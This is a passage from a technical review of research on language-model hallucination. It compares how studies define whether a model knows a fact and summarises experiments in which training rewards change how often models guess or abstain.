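*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can't name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The same model might name the club when asked where Oasis first played. It might name the band only when the prompt resembles the Wikipedia article it learned the fact from, or only once in ten attempts. Researchers disagree about which of these count as knowing the answer.

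In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) require the model to answer the same question correctly every time. Kim and colleagues require only one correct answer, in any wording, and call such knowledge "accessible". Calderon and colleagues use a lenient standard for whether a model has stored a fact, which they call encoding, and a strict one for whether it knows the fact.

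| Study | Term | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues | Knowledge | Six correct answers out of six to the same prompt |
| Kim and colleagues | Accessible knowledge | One correct answer under any wording, instruction or sampling setting |
| Calderon and colleagues | Encoded | Mostly correct on at least one of two prompts that quote the fact's original context |
| Calderon and colleagues | Known | Mostly correct on all four of two direct and two reversed questions |

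Suppose a model correctly answers "Oasis" to two of ten wordings of a question. Kim and colleagues would call the knowledge accessible, while Calderon and colleagues would probably say that the model doesn't know the fact. Simhi and colleagues' verdict would depend on which wording they used.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Simhi and colleagues wanted to collect errors that missing knowledge could not explain. They took general-knowledge questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and tested three openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt began with three sample questions and answers. The model gave its most probable answer, then five more answers with some randomness. The researchers counted the model as knowing the answer if all six matched the reference answer exactly, and as not knowing it if none did. They set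 aside questions with one to five matches.

They then asked the known questions again with one sample answer and some extra text in front, and collected the wrong answers as hallucinations, whether or not the model expressed doubt. For example, Llama 3.1 8B first correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal. After an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it named the Arctic fox.

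The 2024 study used four kinds of extra text. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) dropped the harshest, a set of wrong sample answers, and added requests like those real users write. The table shows the lowest and highest shares of known questions that the three models then got wrong.

| Text before the question | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic request | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
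| Instruction to be truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Request in the voice of a persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Story about a hard test, with typos | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Three wrong sample answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

The truthfulness instruction probably didn't cause all of the errors in its row. The prompts used to establish what the model knew had three sample answers, but most of the later prompts had only one, so some errors may come from having fewer sample answers. Testing a neutral prompt with one sample answer would have shown how many.

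Errors despite knowledge were a small part of the total. On TriviaQA, Llama answered 66.0% of the questions correctly in all six attempts and 30.6% in none. With a realistic request, it got 5.2% of the first group wrong, which is 3.4% of all questions. If it still failed everything in the second group, errors despite knowledge made up about a tenth of its errors. The same calculation gives about a twentieth on Natural Questions, and the other two models have slightly lower shares on both collections. By this test, small models mostly err because they lack the fact. But the test probably overstates ignorance, since six failures with one prompt are weak evidence of how the model would answer another. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge in *HACK* that a model may store a fact that it consistently fails to produce.

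The test can also overstate what a model knows. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and one wrong answer 20%. Simhi and colleagues sampled at a setting that favours the likelier answer, which would raise the 80% to about 94%. The model would then pass the test about 74% of the time. Even a model that was only 60% sure would pass about 16% of the time. Some of the later errors may come from a model that was unsure of the answer to begin with.

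To check their classification, Simhi and colleagues tried to correct the errors without giving the model any new facts. In 2024 they added another instruction to be factual, which corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known questions, depending on the model and prompt, but at most about 3% of the errors on unknown ones. In *HACK* they used steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it answers. They calculated the pattern from the average difference between the model's activity when it answered correctly and when it answered incorrectly. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the others.

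The gap supports the classification, but less strongly than it seems to. An error counts as an error on a known question only if the model had just answered that question correctly six times, so almost any change to the prompt or the model's internal activity could bring back some of those correct answers.

### Traces inside the model

A model's internal activity might differ between errors made from ignorance and errors made despite knowing the answer. In 2024, Simhi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this activity to sort answers into three equally common groups: correct, wrong despite knowledge, and wrong from ignorance. It was right about 50% of the time for the milder prompts and 60% to 70% of the time for the prompts with wrong sample answers, compared with 33% for random guessing. The activity therefore contains some information about the kind of error, but the classifier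 isn't accurate enough to reliably identify why a particular answer was wrong.

Another classifier used the model's internal activity at the end of the question, before the model had answered. It could still predict, to some extent, which questions the model would get wrong after seeing wrong sample answers, even though it knew the right ones. This matters for abstention because it suggests that a model's internal activity can indicate a likely error before the model answers.

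A model's probabilities often give no warning that its answer is wrong. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the next most probable one, and how much the meaning varied between repeated answers. For each measure, the researchers set the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors on questions whose answers the model knew counted as certain. *HACK*, which used a wider range of realistic prompts, found 9% to 43%. Users never see this certainty in the model's probabilities, and it is separate from whether the wording of an answer expresses doubt.

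The same questions tended to produce high-certainty errors under different prompts. This suggests that these figures are not just noise, although a cutoff on an imperfect measure will always leave some errors on the wrong side. Simhi and colleagues compared a prompt in a child's voice with the story about a hard test, using the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions. Of the TriviaQA questions that produced a high-certainty error under either prompt, 36% did so under both. The overlap for randomly chosen errors was 8%.

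The version of Mistral trained to follow instructions also had more extreme probabilities. About 20% of its errors on known questions had a probability of at least 0.9, while about the same share in the version without that training had a probability of at least 0.5. If a correct answer gained one point and an error lost three, the threshold for answering would be a 75% chance of being correct, so a model that acted on a probability of 0.9 would still answer. Heavier penalties would not prevent such errors unless the model also learned to estimate its chances better. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training made the model less well calibrated.

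### One question in many wordings

Kim and colleagues start from a question that a model failed to answer correctly and ask it again under many conditions. The conditions combine rewordings, instructions about the form of the answer, and settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. None of them may add a hint. Let c be any condition, including the original prompt. The question then gets one of three labels:

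- Semantic illusion: the answer is correct for at least one c.
- Expressed uncertainty: the answer is correct for no c, and the model voices doubt for at least one c.
- Confabulation: the model gives a wrong answer without doubt for every c.

The first name comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's.

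One TriviaQA question is which ocean the Java Trench is part of, and the right answer is the Indian Ocean. Suppose a model answers "the Pacific Ocean", and a researcher tries ten rewordings, such as "In which ocean does the Java Trench lie?" If nine produce "the Pacific" and one produces "the Indian Ocean", the question is a semantic illusion. If none produces the right answer but one produces "I'm not sure", it counts as expressed uncertainty. If all ten produce a wrong ocean, it is a confabulation.

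The labels describe the question rather than the answer the user saw, so the two can conflict. Kim and colleagues count semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, but not expressed uncertainty. If the model confidently answered "the Pacific" to the original question but voiced doubt in response to a single rewording, the question would count as expressed uncertainty. If the model first replied "I don't know" and later got one rewording right, the formal definition would make the question a semantic illusion, and therefore a hallucination, although the user had received an honest abstention.

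Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, using up to 30 rewordings of each. The labels stabilized at about ten rewordings, when their agreement with the labels from all 30 reached about 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Some of that agreement was expected because the ten were among the 30. The labels also mostly stayed the same when the sampling settings changed. Llama gave identically worded answers only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time. Kim and colleagues recommend using about ten rewordings with little or no randomness, and checking that the labels have stopped changing.

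Even stable labels could be wrong about whether the model knew the answer, because a lucky guess can look like knowledge. A model that picked one of the five oceans at random would have an 89% chance of naming the right one at least once in ten attempts. For a birthday, the chance would be only about 3%. But 30 rewordings, three instructions and five sampling settings produce 450 answers, which raises the chance of guessing a birthday at least once to about 71%. Real models repeat the same guesses, so these figures overstate the problem. Still, for the typical semantic illusion, Llama answered only 13% of the rewordings correctly and Gemma 17%, or about four or five out of 30, which is no better than chance on a question with only a few plausible answers.

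Kim and colleagues checked whether their rewordings hinted at the answer. On average, rewording a question hardly changed the probability that a model assigned to the reference answer, which is good evidence that the rewordings did not contain hints. However, a model could still have guessed correctly by luck. A stricter rule, such as requiring correct answers to three out of ten rewordings, would count fewer lucky guesses as knowledge, but it would miss facts that a model can produce only when the question is worded in an unusual way.

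Testing under more conditions can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but not the reverse, because earlier correct answers still count. Kim and colleagues therefore call the share of confabulations an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge. But this share can be too low to be an upper bound, for two reasons. A lucky guess removes a question from the confabulations even if the model lacks the fact. The model also never correctly answers the questions labelled as expressed uncertainty, so the bound should include them.

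### The effect of one instruction

Kim and colleagues labelled the same questions twice. The first scheme used three instructions that asked only for a short answer. The second added an instruction to give the most likely answer and to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The table gives the shares of questions not answered correctly, with ten rewordings.

| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
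|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| With "I don't know" added | 64% | 4% | 32% |

The claim that models had access to more than half of the answers they got wrong comes from the first column. That share is far higher than the one implied by Simhi and colleagues' results, mainly because one success in any condition is a much easier test to pass than six successes out of six. Kim and colleagues also filtered the questions, for example to remove ambiguous answers, so the shares don't estimate how often each kind of error occurs in practice.

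Confabulation and expressed uncertainty add up to 38% in the first row and 36% in the second, so the extra instruction hardly changed the share of questions for which the model could never produce the answer. It changed whether the model ever admitted doubt on those questions. For nearly nine tenths of the confabulations, the model lacked the fact, or at least access to it, but was able to express doubt.

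This fits Kalai and colleagues' result with GPT-5-mini, whose guessing rate also depended heavily on its instructions. It doesn't show that the models would abstain reliably, since one admission in any condition changed the label. It also doesn't measure how many correct answers the instruction prevented, because a question counts as a semantic illusion if the model answered it correctly even once, however often it abstained in other conditions.

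### Which errors existing methods find and correct

If the labels describe real differences, methods for reducing hallucinations should work better on some groups than on others. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors. Some use the model's internal activity, others compare several of its answers, and others supply outside information. The methods received the original question without the rewordings or labels.

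When the seven methods that use a measure of uncertainty flagged an error, they corrected about 30% of semantic illusions but only 2% to 4% of confabulations. The difference comes partly from how the errors are labeled. A semantic illusion is a question that the model got right at least once, so a method that changes how the model answers has a fair chance of finding that answer again. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods never saw the rewordings and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use rewording. This rules out direct leakage, but the labels still sort easier questions into the semantic illusion group.

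Methods that add outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, while the other methods corrected almost none, as one would expect if the model lacked the fact. But like the other methods, they did better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. A document helps only if it contains the missing fact and the model uses it, which the legal research tools often failed to do.

Detection varied less between groups. When the instructions asked only for short answers, the seven uncertainty-based methods missed 34% of confabulations and 36% of semantic illusions. With the "I don't know" instruction, they missed 50% of the few confabulations that remained and 36% of semantic illusions. The methods varied widely, with standard deviations of roughly 25 to 34 percentage points, so the 50% is only a rough figure. Still, it makes sense that errors that persist when the model may say "I don't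 know" are harder to catch by looking for uncertainty.

The same seven methods gave their highest hallucination scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, averaging 0.61 out of 1, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. A developer who evaluated such a detector against all wrong answers could think it was good at finding hallucinations when it was mainly good at finding questions on which the model would already express doubt. Methods that read the model's internal activity were the exception, detecting confabulations better than semantic illusions regardless of the number of rewordings.

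### Rival definitions of hallucination

Whether that detector is any good depends on whether an openly doubtful answer counts as a hallucination, and researchers haven't settled this. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers on text with "hallucination" in the title, published between 2021 and 2025 at five leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They sorted the papers by definition:

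| Definition of hallucination | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Any factual error, whether confident or not | 40% |
| Confident or plausible error | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to a given document | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4% |

"I'm not sure, but perhaps the Pacific" is a hallucination under the first definition but not the second. Whether it is one under the third depends on what the document says.

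Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of papers on hallucination. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. Nineteen picked knowledge availability, meaning whether the model lacks the fact or misapplies it, as one of the most important distinctions. The sample is small, but the respondents answered before they saw the proposed labels.

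Few papers test this distinction before drawing conclusions from it. About 15% of the 91 papers concluded that fixing the errors required outside knowledge and also did at least one of three things: treated hallucination as a factual error of some kind, separated it from uncertainty, or used uncertainty to detect it. Most of these papers, 11% of the total, did not check whether rewording the question or changing the instructions removed the errors. Their conclusion may be correct, but errors that a different prompt would fix can look the same as errors caused by missing knowledge.

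### Facts that are stored but not recalled

Neither Simhi's nor Kim's group can tell whether a fact the model never produces is absent from its weights or merely hard to retrieve. Calderon and colleagues tried to separate these cases by giving the model as much help as possible without stating the answer. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested each with two prompts. One gave the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears and had the model continue it. The other replaced the last sentence of that text with a direct question. They counted a fact as encoded if the model was correct in more than half of its gradable responses to either prompt.

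Calderon and colleagues then asked about the fact without the article, in two directions and two wordings each. For example, they might ask where Oasis played its first gig, and in reverse, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. They counted the model as knowing the fact only if it was right more than half the time on each of the four questions. They repeated these questions with "thinking", in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They collected eight responses to each prompt from 13 models, for a total of about 4.5 million.

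GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts without thinking, and 11% to 12% with it. GPT-5.2 had encoded more than 70% of the facts that it didn't know even with thinking. Smaller models had encoded fewer facts. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had failed to encode 85% of them, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. This helps explain why the models tested by Simhi and colleagues, which had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, more often lacked the answer.

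The results for obscure facts complicate the usual explanation of why models get them wrong. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. For Gemini 3 Pro without thinking, the rates were:

| | Least visited pages | Most visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled, of those encoded | 63.3% | 84.6% |
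| Not encoded, of all facts | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Encoded but not recalled, of all facts | 35% | 15% |

The last two rows follow from the first two. Gemini's failure rate was about 24 percentage points higher on the obscure facts, and failures of recall account for about 19 of those points. Earlier findings that models do worse on obscure court cases, or on subjects without a Wikipedia page, therefore don't show that the facts are missing from the weights. Missing knowledge may still be the explanation in those cases, because Wikipedia is an unusually prominent source and Calderon and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other texts.

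Their two standards also exaggerate the gap between storage and recall. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to count as having encoded a fact, but all four to count as knowing it. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would count as having encoded 99% of the facts but knowing only 66%. With an 80% chance, the figures would be 96% and 41%. The scoring alone could therefore produce a small gap in encoding and a large one in recall. Tests of the same fact are far from independent, so the real distortion is probably smaller than in these examples.

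The effect of thinking is better evidence. In models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. None of the questions required several steps of reasoning. Thinking also made correct answers more consistent, whereas lucky guesses should have made them more variable. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. Another possible explanation is that the facts counted as encoded are easier to work out, and the researchers accept that inference could explain part of the difference.

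Reversed questions give similar evidence. GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Thinking reduced this gap from nine points to two. When Calderon and colleagues offered four answers to choose from, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. The models could evidently recognise connections they often failed to produce.

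Calderon and colleagues compared wordings close to Wikipedia's with more natural ones in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. But they compared overall distributions of scores, which stay the same if a new wording helps on some questions and hurts on equally many others. A search for any successful wording would still find many. Calderon and colleagues' models were also generally larger. Both results can therefore be right, and together they suggest that no style of wording is generally better, although the wording can matter for a particular question.

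Kim and colleagues did not test the model with thinking, and three of their four instructions asked only for a short answer. Some of the confabulations they found may therefore involve facts that the model could have recalled by writing out a few steps first.

### Rewards and subject areas

None of these studies observes how developers rewarded the models or changes the reward. Simhi and colleagues come closest with their story about a hard test, which advises that guessing is better than not answering because trying can earn partial credit. The story raised errors on known questions by less than three percentage points compared with the instruction to be truthful. This is weak evidence against an effect of rewards, because the story also contained typos and implied that the person answering was not very able. An incentive to guess should also matter mainly on questions the model can't answer,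 since the right answer already earns the most on a known question.

When a model gets a question wrong despite knowing the answer, neither missing knowledge nor rewards for answering neatly explains the error, since a binary reward would have favored the correct answer. Rewards could still contribute if a change in the prompt made the model less sure and its training had taught it to answer anyway. To test this, researchers would have to measure whether training with a different reward made the model more willing to abstain on these questions.

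The studies also provide little evidence about differences between subject areas. Simhi and colleagues report results by dataset, and Kim and colleagues give no breakdown by subject. Calderon and colleagues sorted their Wikipedia pages into nine topics to balance the sample, but they mainly compared obscure facts with popular ones and the two directions of questioning with each other. The rate of errors despite knowledge can vary with the questions, however. It was roughly twice as high on Natural Questions as on TriviaQA, although Natural Questions may also contain more questions with several acceptable answers, and exact matching would mark the alternatives as errors.

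Researchers could apply the same tests to law or medicine by replacing the Wikipedia articles with court opinions or clinical guidelines. Calderon and colleagues built their questions automatically, suggest that the method may work on other collections of text, and say a full test of one leading model costs about $500. The tests suit short questions with one right answer better than they suit conversations, in which earlier turns can also affect the answer. The tests can't distinguish absent from inaccessible knowledge when a question concerns something invented, because no wording can recover a fact that doesn't exist.

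## Experiments that change the reward during training

To study why a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact, researchers train copies of the model under different rewards and compare the results. These experiments show that the reward strongly affects how often a model abstains. They rarely isolate the reward's effect on hallucination, because the same training often changes how many questions the model can answer. Most use mathematics or general knowledge questions, some use medical or biomedical ones, and none reports separate results for law.

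### How a reward becomes an update

Reinforcement learning is the general name for training a model with rewards. Most of these experiments use a group-based version called GRPO, in which the model responds to the same question several times. The algorithm then compares each response with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group vary. Responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all the responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

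Suppose a model responds to question A with two correct answers, three wrong ones and three abstentions, and to question B with five wrong answers and three abstentions. A three-way reward differs from a binary one only in giving −1, not 0, for a wrong answer. The advantages are:

| Response | A, binary | A, three-way | B, binary | B, three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | +1.44 | none given | none given |
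| Abstention | −0.58 | +0.16 | 0 | +1.29 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −1.12 | 0 | −0.77 |

Under the binary reward, an abstention can never have a positive advantage, and it loses probability whenever the group contains a correct answer. Under the three-way reward, question B pushes the model strongly towards abstaining. *TruthRL* (2025) gives the example of a group with one abstention and one hallucination, which only the three-way reward scores differently. In training, abstention quickly fell to nearly zero under the binary reward but stayed at a meaningful level under the three-way reward.

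### General-knowledge questions

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions and tested them on other questions from the same collection. The table shows results as shares of all questions, plus the guessing rate calculated from those shares. The untrained models had instructions to abstain when uncertain.

| Model and reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Guessing rate |
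|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no extra training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 90% |
| Llama, binary | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100% |
| Llama, three-way | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 18% |
| Qwen, no extra training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | 58% |
| Qwen, binary | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | 100% |
| Qwen, three-way | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6% |

Both models stopped abstaining under the binary reward, but the share of wrong answers fell for Llama and rose for Qwen. Llama had rarely abstained before, so its accuracy rose by more than its abstentions fell. Qwen had abstained on about a third of the questions, and its wrong answers increased by more than its correct ones. A model's hallucination rate can therefore fall even when the model has started to guess every time.

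Knowledge availability changed in this experiment. At least 11.6 points of Llama's 17.6-point gain must have come from questions it used to get wrong, even if it got every question right on which it had previously abstained. It probably didn't learn most of those answers in training, because the test used different questions. Training may have helped it recall facts it had already stored, as thinking did in Calderon and colleagues' tests. It is less likely that Llama improved by learning the expected form of an answer, since supervised training on the reference answers also teaches that form and raised accuracy only to 40.0%.

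The reward still clearly affected guessing. Models trained with a binary reward could answer more questions than before, but they guessed on all the others. The three-way reward cut Llama's errors to 11.5% of questions, but Llama also answered 21 fewer questions in 100 correctly than it did after binary training.

Gao and colleagues trace this loss to groups like the one for question B, which contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer. Such groups are common early in training, and training on them pushes the model towards abstaining. In one run with small batches, the model soon abstained on every question.

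Their remedy makes the reward depend on whether any response in the group is correct. If at least one is, wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer −1. During the first stage of training, half of the questions use a binary reward instead, so that the model improves its recall before it settles into abstaining. After training, Llama got 42.7% of the questions right and 16.7% wrong, and Qwen got 26.3% right and 24.2% wrong. Both models improved on both measures, although their accuracy stayed well below what the binary reward achieved.

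When the first stage used the binary reward for all questions, the model stopped abstaining. The second stage could not reverse this because the model no longer produced any abstentions for the algorithm to reward. A model's guessing can therefore depend on rewards from an earlier stage of training, even after developers have changed them.

### Questions without an answer

Researchers can rule out changes in recall by testing models on questions that nobody can answer. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. They also had OpenAI's o3-mini make problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition. One altered problem about a list of consecutive integers no longer gave the first integer, so it had many possible solutions. A model with ordinary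 training assumed there were 18 integers and answered "37".

Ordinary training reduced abstention in all four models, on two sets of unanswerable mathematics problems and one set of unanswerable factual questions. For example, the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and on 8% afterwards. Learning the answers can't explain this drop, because the problems have no answers.

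Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only abstaining earned credit. This made abstaining more likely to be rewarded, without adding a penalty for errors. The table shows how often the models abstained after ordinary and mixed training.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems | Altered competition problems | Unanswerable factual questions |
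|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% |

The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics usually fell by no more than five percentage points, but by up to ten on a set of 40 competition problems.

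The change in the last column is striking because the models had trained only on mathematics, while the factual questions included one about where all aliens are located. But all of the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the models may also have begun to abstain on factual questions they could have answered, without the test detecting it. A model that abstained on factual questions indiscriminately would also be expected to have a 99% abstention rate. The training data could have encouraged this a little, because about 13% of o3-mini's alterations in a sample that Song and colleagues checked by hand had failed to produce a proper unanswerable problem.

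### Different penalties and rewards for abstaining

Other experiments vary the size of the reward. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention r, which they varied from −0.5 to 0.3. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. The last two columns show the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

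| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The questions had four options, so even a random guess has a 25% chance of being right. At a reward of −0.5, guessing is therefore never worse on average than abstaining, and neither model abstained.

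Under the same higher rewards, Granite abstained much more often than Qwen, probably because it knew less. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right. Once the threshold rose above that level, answering every question scored worse than abstaining on every question, and Granite abstained on most or all of them. Qwen started at 67.5%, above every threshold in the table, and kept answering most questions.

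The test had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could be off by about ten points. Without any training, Qwen got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong when it was allowed to abstain. Only the highest reward clearly lowered that error rate, but it also considerably reduced the share of correct answers.

The abstention reward also can't increase abstention unless the model sometimes abstains during training. On competition mathematics, Granite abstained on 0.03% of problems before training. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, its accuracy rose to 66%, but it still didn't abstain.

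Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) ran a larger experiment in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varying the penalty for errors. They trained Qwen3 1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth, and tested it on 10,000 more. Each puzzle contains all the facts needed to solve it, so missing facts can't explain the differences between the trained models, though differences in reasoning could.

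With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 cut errors to below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

The run with a penalty of 10 gives some evidence that a model may still be able to solve puzzles it abstains on. The model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training but on only about 10% later, while it kept abstaining on nearly all the hard ones. Evidently, it had not permanently lost its ability to solve the easy puzzles.

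Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5 4B on competition mathematics. A penalty of 1 reduced errors from 11.4% of problems to 6.25%, while the share of correct answers fell by about one point, to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 reduced errors to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and got about 63% right. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 eliminated about seven correct answers for each error it prevented. That is reasonable if an error does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but not for most homework questions.

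They report a similar trade-off on medical exam questions, and it carried over to a second medical exam that they hadn't used in training. By contrast, just telling 11 existing models about penalties as high as 100 had little effect. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions, so they responded even less to the penalties than the models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did.

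### When a model stops answering

Even a small reward for abstaining can lead a model to abstain almost every time. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.05, so answering had the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success exceeded 5%. The model nevertheless abstained on 99.9% of the questions and got none right. Early in training it was probably still bad at searching, so abstaining was an easier way to earn a reward.

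The collapse did not happen when the researchers first trained the model on 5,000 examples of a stronger model searching and reasoning successfully. The results still depended on the reward for abstaining, even with retrieval. With no such reward, this version got 55.2% of the questions right and about 44% wrong. With a fixed reward of 0.2, it got 48.8% right and 27% wrong. An adaptive reward, which was higher on questions that an earlier version of the model had usually failed, gave a better trade-off of 52.9% right and 28% wrong.

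Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how such a collapse can silence a model even on questions it can answer. Let s be the probability that the model answers a question, and v the adjustable quantity that determines s. In a simplified model of training, the change in v is proportional to

s(1 − s) × [expected gain from answering − β(v − v₀)]

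The second term in the brackets is a common safeguard that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, where v₀ is the starting value of v and β is the strength of the pull. The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. So as the model stops answering, both the reward for a correct answer and the safeguard lose their effect.

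Collapse also requires that answering every question loses points on average, and that questions share some of the weights that determine whether the model answers. Under those conditions, the model can learn from its errors on unfamiliar questions to abstain on familiar ones too. Developers may not notice, because the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops losing points.

To test this, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of general-knowledge questions that it usually got right and others that it usually got wrong. They then tracked 500 test questions that it could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering one of them fell from essentially 100% to below 1%. Yet when forced to answer, the model still got 94–97% right. Of all these experiments, this is the best evidence that a reward can change how often a model abstains while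 its underlying knowledge stays the same.

When the researchers removed the rewards for questions the model usually got wrong in a control run, it kept answering the familiar ones, which suggests that those rewards caused the collapse. A model's abstention rate in a domain it knows well may therefore depend on what other domains were in its training mixture. But Che and colleagues deliberately built a mixture that would satisfy their conditions. Their model also chose between answering and abstaining with a single token, and they didn't test refusals in free text. In a single run with a larger model, the collapse lasted more than 6,000 steps before the model began answering again.

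Che and colleagues recommend requiring the model to answer every question and report its confidence. The developer withholds answers whose confidence is too low, but only after training. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the reported confidence, the reward is

2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

The squared term gives the model the highest expected reward when it reports its true confidence, and the 2Y term keeps it from gaining by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right. Without the 2Y, reporting 30% confidence earns 0.79 on average, but giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 1. With the 2Y, the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average and the deliberate error still earns 1. In the experiments, this reward raised the small model's accuracy from 43% to 69% and made its confidence more accurate. Training improved both what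 the model could answer and its judgement about when to answer, so these experiments also did not hold knowledge fixed.

### Training for a stated level of confidence

With a fixed penalty, a developer has to train a separate model for each level of caution. Ideally, users could state how reliable they want the answers to be, and one model would adjust. An earlier method, ERT, tried to teach this by putting a target p in the prompt and giving a reward of −p/(1 − p) for a wrong answer, but the model's behavior did not change with the target. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) showed that the cause was largely the formula for the advantage.

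Suppose half of a group's responses are wrong and half are abstentions. A wrong answer gets a reward of −1 with a target of 50% and −9 with a target of 90%. After the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, wrong answers have an advantage of −1 and abstentions +1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. It can affect the advantages only if a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and few groups do.

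He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards for high targets, because very large penalties would otherwise have dominated training. They then trained Qwen3 4B on mathematics and on questions that require combining several facts. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of attempted answers from about 68% to 81%. When they restored the division, the target again had no effect on the model's behavior. The same nominal reward can therefore have different effects depending on how the algorithm processes it, so outsiders couldn't necessarily infer from a developer's published scoring rule how strongly training had rewarded answering.

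### Effects in other subject areas

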